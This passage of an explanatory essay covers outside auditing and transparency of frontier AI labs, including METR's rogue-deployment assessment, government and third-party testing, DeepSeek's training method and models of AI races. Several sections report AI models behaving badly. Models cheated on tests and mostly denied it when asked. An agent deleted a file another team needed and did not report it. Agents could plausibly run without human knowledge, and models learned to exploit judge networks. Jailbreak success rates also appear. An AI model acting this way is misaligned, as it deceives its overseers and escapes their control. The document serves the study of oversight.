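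Even a basic audit can help when a system card leaves out information that readers need. Auditors can ask for a specific record. If the company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing

Anthropic campaigned for disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay that he still thinks this was right for its time, but that "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence is Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which he thinks showed how AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt the financial system and critical infrastructure. He thinks biological risks may soon follow, and perhaps serious risks from autonomous AI not long after.

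Amodei wants the government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. They would assess four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model's release only if the testers found an unacceptable risk of one of these dangers. The law would also need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

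Supporters of disclosure can reasonably say that this is how their plan was meant to work, since a lab waited until it understood a danger better and then proposed a rule to address it. But the head of the lab decided when the evidence was sufficient, and the federal government has not acted on his conclusion. At the end of September 2026, President Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress remained deadlocked.

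Amodei's plan is stronger than the one from Brundage and colleagues because it would include the power to block deployment. Their auditors could publish a damning report but couldn't stop a release. But his plan is narrower, because their auditors would also examine how a company uses models it never releases.

### The practical objections

Compulsory testing would need many more qualified examiners than now exist. Brundage and colleagues write that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts, and that one of the most urgent challenges is to expand the auditing profession quickly without lowering its quality. Demand for auditors may already be rising. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for independent audits and a board-level committee at each company to review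 its controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the agreement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation that leaves some questions open.

One such question is who would check the auditors. Desai, who raises it in *Schellman CEO* (2026), heads a firm that sells AI assurance services and so has an interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose frauds continued while they were being audited, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The danger may be greater in AI because there are so few frontier labs to work for. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit overseer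 that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with standards approved by the government.

Examiners also lack settled standards. According to Brundage and colleagues, many benchmarks are of poor quality or have leaked into training data, and evaluators rarely publish detailed accounts of the threats they test for. A compulsory audit could become a formality under these conditions. The labs may try to write common standards themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. A shared body would stop each lab from setting its own test,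 but Gallagher's objection would still apply if the labs controlled it.

Outside checks also create a security risk, because anyone who can inspect a model's parameters or safeguards might leak them or have them stolen. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from company mergers, in which small teams read sensitive documents in isolated rooms under strict contracts. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its secrets from the other, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. These protections are therefore least proven for the deep access that levels 3 and 4 require.

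Small developers have their own reason to object. A $1 million audit would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year, but only 0.01 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. A delay of several months could hurt the smaller company even more. Amodei's computing threshold would exempt many small developers, and Brundage and colleagues would reserve the more expensive audits for the most advanced labs. These provisions help, but a new company would still face the full cost just as it became able to compete with the leaders. If audits were voluntary instead, only the careful labs would pay for them.

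### METR's pilot inside four labs

METR carried out the broadest test of outside checking so far between 16 February and 16 March 2026, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents that the companies use for their own work could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

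Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with its own tests and with incidents the companies had reported to it privately. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tests included four METR benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges.

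METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. It expected larger risks within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. No single lab could have published this conclusion, because none has access to the other three labs' internal information.

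METR says at the start of its report that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. When a lab redacts its own report, the public has only the lab's word that the missing passages don't matter. Here the assurance came from METR, which had read the passages, although it admits that its judgement was subjective and that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

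METR discloses other weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether another lab started the exercise and left. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected such choices. The labs also supply model access and tokens, the units that measure model use, for METR's wider research.

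METR could verify what the models did in its own tests, but not whether the companies had told it everything about their internal use. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, the pilot went beyond level 1 by looking at companies as well as models, but it was short and relied heavily on what the companies supplied.

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on how to improve arrangements that place outside evaluators inside labs. They want evaluators to have the same access as a lab's own senior risk staff, and reliable funding even when their findings embarrass the lab. Labs could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect specific interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Each lab would also host several evaluation organisations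 and let them disagree in public. METR's pilot did not meet the condition on redactions, because the companies could remove any non-public information about themselves. The signatories see embedded evaluators as a complement to public transparency and don't want labs to publish less because of them.

### Testing by governments

The US government's testing agreements with five companies let officials examine models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers addressed before releasing their models. Government testers have also received deeper access than most outside evaluators, in some cases including internal documents and models' written reasoning.

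The agreements are voluntary, however, and the public sees little of what they produce. After an executive order in June 2026, the government began talks with AI companies about voluntary standards for releasing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). In August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, it finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date. The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

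Britain's AI Security Institute was more open that summer. It tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and published its finding that all five had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most did not acknowledge the cheating when the testers asked about it. These results gave readers specific information about how the models behave. An American announcement that a model has completed its tests would mean little to someone who doesn't know what the tests were or what counts as a pass.

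Government testers may also come under political pressure. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been reporting informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The report doesn't establish that anyone changed a test result, but it makes Amodei's condition about political favouritism more important. Officials who could block a release would have far more power over a disfavoured company than the testers have now.

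### Testing released models from the outside

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and publish every result, so a lab can't leave out results it dislikes.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per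 cent. Readers could hardly make this comparison from system cards, because each lab chooses its own tests.

Gray Swan also measures how well safeguards work when people try to get help with chemical or biological weapons. A single chemical weapons request got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4 per cent of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7 per cent. The company finds new attack methods through public competitions. In its November competition, 4,508 people made about 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8 per cent succeeded.

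These tests can check how a released model behaves and whether its safeguards resist known attacks, but not the lab's training methods, security or unreleased models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes the results harder to game, but it also keeps outsiders from fully checking the company's work.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to more serious dangers. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, but the benchmark measures only ordinary tasks.

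### What companies do with the findings

An outside test makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, covers 449 evaluations by governments, academics and specialist organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86 per cent) they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Governments took up 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings in their policy, but only one case involved binding action.

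The 86 per cent figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because a lab that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The problems that labs fixed after government testing could easily fall into this group. But someone who relies on public documents can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, a difficulty that led critics to ask for outside checks. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend similar formal procedures for AI, under which companies would have to respond to findings and somebody would verify the fixes.

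## How much labs should publish: the cases for more and for less

Independent auditors could examine a lab's secrets without publishing them, but some researchers object to the secrecy itself. They want labs to publish their training data, methods, and figures on computing power and usage, so that other scientists can reproduce results and study harms. Others fear that such detail would help attackers or rival labs, and that labs in a closer race would spend less time on safety.

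### The open-science argument

The most detailed list of what a lab could publish comes from academics who score AI developers. They began the series with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aiming to get developers to share more about how they build and release models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checks companies against 100 items. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and energy), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

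Training data matters partly because it affects what a test score means. If a model scores 90 per cent on a mathematics test whose questions and answers were in its training data, the score may reflect memory more than skill. Outsiders can't easily check for this overlap without access to the data. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues examined adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests. Overlap with safety tests could also make a model look safer than it is.

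Researchers who study harm also need to know how people use a model. A dozen reports of bad medical advice suggest a much higher rate of bad advice if a thousand people asked for it than if ten million did. Wan and colleagues therefore ask labs for usage data by country and type of task, and for reports of misuse. They also ask about the pay and location of the workers who produce training data, and the energy and water that training uses.

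A few developers already publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released its OLMo language model in 2024 with the training data, the code, and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) argued that scientists need these details to study models' biases and risks. With the saved copies, for example, a researcher can find the point in training at which a model acquired a bias and look at the text it was trained on around then.

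Wan and colleagues think secrecy is largely a company's own choice, because IBM met all 34 criteria on what goes into a model while two other companies met none. IBM's example is limited evidence for this, because IBM had less to lose than leading labs do. Its Granite model is small and far from the frontier, so a competitor would gain little from knowing how IBM built it. Wan and colleagues themselves note that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about data, and that companies may regard their computing power as a competitive advantage.

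### What others did with DeepSeek's method

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1-preview, four months earlier but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek later expanded its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which is now detailed enough to follow step by step.

DeepSeek started from an existing language model and gave it mathematics, programming and logic questions whose answers a computer could check. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward, r, for a correct answer, and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

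advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits to prevent abrupt changes in the model. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

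The paper also includes the training settings. It reports that DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge answers on reasoning tasks, because the company had observed that models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training. Knowing this in advance could save a competitor a good deal of time and money.

Other groups immediately tried to reproduce the results, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed their attempts. DeepSeek had not released its training data, and its original paper left out many settings, so the groups had to work these out for themselves. One project, Light-R1, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 79,000 examples, and the model scored 73.0 per cent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's own model of that size, a smaller relative of R1 trained on 800,000 examples, had scored 72.6 per cent.

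But Light-R1 and most similar projects produced their training examples by running R1 itself, so they depended on the released model at least as much as on the paper. They also matched DeepSeek's smaller models rather than the full R1.

The replications also showed how open science can catch errors. Several groups published their datasets, and the Light-R1 team found that some contained questions from a popular mathematics benchmark. Anyone who trained on those datasets and then reported a high score on that benchmark would have misled readers, perhaps unknowingly.

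DeepSeek acknowledged that its openness carried risks. R1's stronger reasoning could make dangerous plans more practical if someone got around its safeguards, and anyone could weaken those safeguards by retraining the public model. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Open weights without an explanation

People often call a model open when its developer has released only the weights (the trained parameters). Anyone with suitable hardware can use the weights to run the model, experiment on it or retrain it, but they don't come with an account of the training data, the tests the developer ran or the problems it found.

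Among the open-weight developers that Wan and colleagues scored for transparency, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. DeepSeek thus disclosed much more about R1's training method than about most other subjects, such as how people use the model.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, but a quarter of the models had no safety-specific fields, and only about a fifth had an acceptable use policy. Many safety sections warned only in general terms that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how the model had been tested. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

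Chae and colleagues are particularly concerned about missing information on a model's origins. Developers often train one model on another's outputs, as the Light-R1 team did. If they don't disclose this, a company that builds a product on the new model can't tell whether the model's refusals of certain requests came from deliberate safety training or were copied from an older model along with that model's flaws.

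A lab that releases weights without an explanation creates most of the danger people associate with openness but only some of the scientific benefit, though researchers can still learn a great deal by experimenting on a model they can download. A lab could instead publish its data sources and test methods and keep the weights private.

### Why OpenAI began to withhold

OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 in a paper in February 2019 but released only a small version of the model. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

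Staged release gave OpenAI and other researchers some months to look for misuse and work on detecting machine-written text. It couldn't have kept the technology scarce for much longer, because the paper described the method and the necessary computing power was affordable.

In 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size and training details out of its report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The company said it planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of publication.

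OpenAI cited both competition and safety for everything it left out, so readers can't judge whether safety required any particular omission. A parameter count is of little use to a criminal who doesn't have the model, but it could help a competitor estimate what the model cost to train and run. A detailed training method might help both, if the criminal had enough computing power.

### When publication helps attackers

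*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a way to decide what to publish. Publication can help both people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it, so a lab should ask which group gains more. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge, would soon find it themselves, or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if they can turn the knowledge into an effective fix and get the fix to everyone who needs it.

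The usual argument for publishing comes from software security. Once a researcher reveals a flaw, the manufacturer can write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that AI research works the same way. If someone publishes a better way to generate convincing lies, no patch can protect everyone who reads them. Institutions might need years to change how they check evidence, while attackers could use the method immediately.

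The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more concerned about competition between labs than about criminals. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he expected greater openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people could use and improve the technology. But he worried about the period just before someone builds a superintelligent system. If every lab had the same algorithms, the leaders would be closer together, and none could slow down without losing its place.

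Bostrom gives the example of a lab that needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling an otherwise finished system. The lab can do this work if it has a year's lead, but with only a month's lead it must either skip the work or let a less careful competitor go first. A narrow lead would also discourage any precaution that made a system slower or less capable.

Bostrom acknowledged that secrecy is also dangerous, because it makes it more likely that one small group will control the technology and its benefits. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness partly because many of them feared this concentration of power. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and a lab's goals was probably good in both the short and long term, and he favoured letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a lab's plans.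 He had doubts about sharing code, scientific methods and possibly capabilities.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled such a race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

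A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is low.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε/n to the chance of a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

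Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it stayed behind. To remove this incentive, the leader lowers its safety until the payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e. With an enmity (e) of 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If it were 0.5 ahead, it could choose complete safety.

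There is also an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take risks and strong ones take fewer or none, so the winner is dangerous mainly when all the teams happen to be weak. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and importance of skill | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's is known |
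|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But when the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters a great deal, as in the third row, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only their own. With five teams, competition has already made the race so dangerous that information adds little to the risk. Lower enmity makes the race safer in all three information cases, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that would lower enmity.

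This result is easy to misapply to publication, because the information in the model is about how capable the teams are, which labs already advertise. The model gives no reason to hide safety tests or safeguards. It does give an indirect reason to hide training methods, because a rival that adopts a published method may narrow the gap with the leader, and the leader chooses less safety when the gap is smaller.

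### What later models change

The teams in this model run one race, and a disaster hurts them all equally. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Moniz Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead model developers competing over many rounds. A developer that skips safety precautions moves faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its own gains. Whether it benefits from ignoring safety depends heavily on the length of the race, and it does benefit if it can win quickly. This suggests information about a rival's progress is more dangerous when labs believe the race is nearly over.

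Agreements between the teams could also reduce the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the original model with a promise by firms to give away much of any enormous profit. Winning is then worth less to each firm, so each has less reason to take risks to win. Firms rarely want to abandon the promise even after they learn one another's capabilities, so the damage from openness depends partly on what else the labs have agreed to.

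Real labs know only part of what their rivals can do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reflects this by assuming that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, when it deploys them. Until then, rivals have to guess how far ahead an unreleased model might be. A frightened lab could guess too high and cut corners to catch up with a rival that was never ahead. The 2013 model leaves out this possibility because its teams know either a rival's exact capability or only the range.

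*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports some experimental evidence that competitors take more risks when they are behind. A lab has to believe it is behind to react this way, so a rival's impressive published results could lead it to take more risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. If so, labs may publish least when competition is intense, which is also when people outside most need to know what they are doing.

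None of these models has been fitted to actual labs, and nobody can measure a lab's enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. The models can show which assumptions matter, but not how much a particular lab should publish.

### How long secrecy lasts

The argument for withholding methods is stronger if secrecy slows rivals down. DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models about four months after o1-preview, although OpenAI hadn't published the training method. DeepSeek may have already been working on the same idea, so the gap doesn't show how long it would have taken to copy o1 from scratch. But OpenAI had shown everyone that the approach worked, which is valuable information even without the method.

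More recent figures also suggest that leads are short. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a hearing that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports his testimony and an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by 6–10 months in 2025 and 4–7 months in mid-2026.

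Meserole blames part of the change on distillation, in which a developer sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described large-scale attempts by Chinese labs to do this. According to Just Security, the head of the White House's science office said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Even if a lab publishes none of its methods, anyone with an account can learn much of what its model can do.

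These figures weaken the case for secrecy about methods but don't refute it. The lead shrank during a period when the leading labs disclosed little about training, so withholding papers didn't preserve it, though it might have shrunk faster if they had published everything. Even a few months can matter, since the control work in Bostrom's example would take six months. The people who cite the figures also have a stake in them. Meserole represents large American labs, and the article's authors had developed a legislative proposal to let such labs cooperate more freely.

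### Telling fewer people

A lab can also share sensitive information only with the people who need it. The Frontier Model Forum exists partly for this purpose. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange some information about security risks. SpaceXAI and startups aren't members, so a warning shared through the forum may not reach every developer with the same problem.

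Competition law also limits what members can discuss. Meserole testified that fear of breaking it had made them cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation, and that they had not talked about countermeasures at all. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks or agree to delay a release because of them. Companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. Without these conditions, a private agreement among the largest labs to hold back products could serve as cover for limiting competition.

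Labs are now using staged release again, with much more at stake than in 2019. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, September 2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release its Astra model widely but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic had similarly given selected partners a preview of Mythos so that they could strengthen their defences. The public learns that the ability exists, and defenders get some time to prepare before attackers can use it.

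Two disclosures about cryptography in 2026 show how a lab might choose its audience. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found with its AI. Anthropic said when it published them that neither affected any system in use. In *some notes about anthropics new results*, the cryptographer Green (2026) explained that outsiders could easily verify one attack by running the code, while the other needed more work from human experts. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green also welcomed the timing. The world is moving to new encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, and public attempts to break them now could give people more confidence in those that survive.

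The companies handled later findings differently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said publicly that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant encryption, and they urged everyone to adopt those standards sooner.

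Shevlane and Dafoe's test supports treating the July and December cases differently. In July, attackers had no live systems to use the findings against, and cryptographers could learn from them. In December, the fix already existed, but organisations needed time to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Defenders could act on the warning without knowing how the attacks worked, which is the information that would help attackers most.

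The companies still revealed that AI had found such weaknesses, so other labs now know that the search is worthwhile. They defend the research by arguing that adversaries would make similar discoveries even if legitimate researchers slowed down, and they note that America isn't the only country with AI labs. The public has to accept their assurance that there is no immediate threat. It also can't check their statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because they withheld the dates.

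## Do other labs follow when one lab publishes?

Bommasani and colleagues hoped that labs which published their safety measures would shame others into doing the same. Other labs did follow to some extent. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by early 2025, and by the end of that year Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were all releasing model or system cards. But more than half of the frameworks appeared around a deadline companies had agreed with governments, and labs that released a model without a card faced few consequences.

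### How safety frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and companies took it up in bursts.

| Period | Companies publishing their first framework | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| January to May 2024, before the Seoul summit | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| After the Seoul summit, to the end of 2024 | Naver, Magic | 5 |
| Around the French summit of February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (in draft) | 12 |
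| March to December 2025 | None | 12 |

Seven companies published frameworks around the time their Seoul commitments fell due, and METR's count was still twelve that December. New frameworks would probably have appeared at a steadier rate if labs had mainly been copying one another, so the deadline is the most likely reason for those seven. It can't explain the frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI, which published months before the Seoul summit, or from Magic, which published in 2024 and signed the commitments only in 2025. Google DeepMind published four days before the companies signed in Seoul, so the approaching summit may have affected its timing.

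All twelve companies that published a framework are among the twenty that signed, so the other eight signatories didn't do what they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the eight as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR doesn't count either as a framework for severe risks.

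DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, and neither had a framework by June 2026. Signing therefore seems to make publication more likely. But a company that already planned to write a framework would have been more willing to sign, so the summit doesn't account for all of the difference.

Imitation is easier to see in the frameworks' content. Anthropic's weapons threshold concerns people with basic technical training. OpenAI's similarly refers to "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and Microsoft's to someone with a STEM education. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons. METR publishes sample frameworks and offers to help companies write their own, so some of the resemblance may come from a shared adviser.

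The later companies copied selectively, though. Only six of the twelve frameworks cover the automation of AI research, a danger mostly inside the lab. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, although every signatory had promised to set thresholds.

Employees who change jobs may take the practice with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and OpenAI published its own framework three months after Anthropic did. Meta's approach to severe risks changed after it reorganised its AI leadership, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). These cases are weak evidence at most, since OpenAI and Meta had other reasons to act.

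Expected laws probably influenced revisions more than first editions. California passed SB 53 seven months after the French summit. The European Union was already drafting its code of practice at the time of the summit, so some companies may have wanted a framework ready for it, but Meta published a framework in February 2025 and refused to sign the code that summer. The link is clearer for revisions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Most of SB 53's provisions were due to take effect in January 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

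Labs can also follow each other in backing away from commitments. All of these companies except xAI have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have made similar promises but published much less. Seventeen of them endorsed a set of AI safety commitments, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from early 2025. That January, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a consensus forming between Chinese and Western developers that might lead informally to international rules. DeepSeek then did not join a second round of commitments. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article from later that year, reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed commitments in Seoul had done what they promised.

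Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published the first detailed Chinese framework in July 2025, along with the results of tests for severe risks. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

One explanation is that Chinese companies answer mainly to their regulators. They must file their algorithms with the authorities and carry out security assessments before releasing many products, and they can be fined heavily or lose a licence if they break these rules. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this may partly explain why they make few voluntary commitments, because a company that reports to the government gains less from making promises to the public. But the institute also found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks, so a company could meet every regulatory requirement and still have no plan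 for a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under the name Zhipu, has gone further than the other Chinese companies. It was the only one to answer the institute's 2026 survey, and its chief executive signed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, for testing and strengthening, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic had also begun to hold back hacking abilities that year. Two weeks is short, and nobody can recall the weights once they are out, but Z.ai did this before it had published a framework.

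In November, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Three of its eight contributors work at Z.ai and five at Concordia AI. Its title refers to open-weight models in general, so it may not count as the company policy that Z.ai promised in Seoul. It is still the closest any Chinese signatory has come to fulfilling that promise.

People from other Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax) are listed as contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). It recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous abilities before release when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Western frameworks contain similar measures. However, the document doesn't commit the contributors' employers to these measures or represent any institution's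 position.

### How system cards spread

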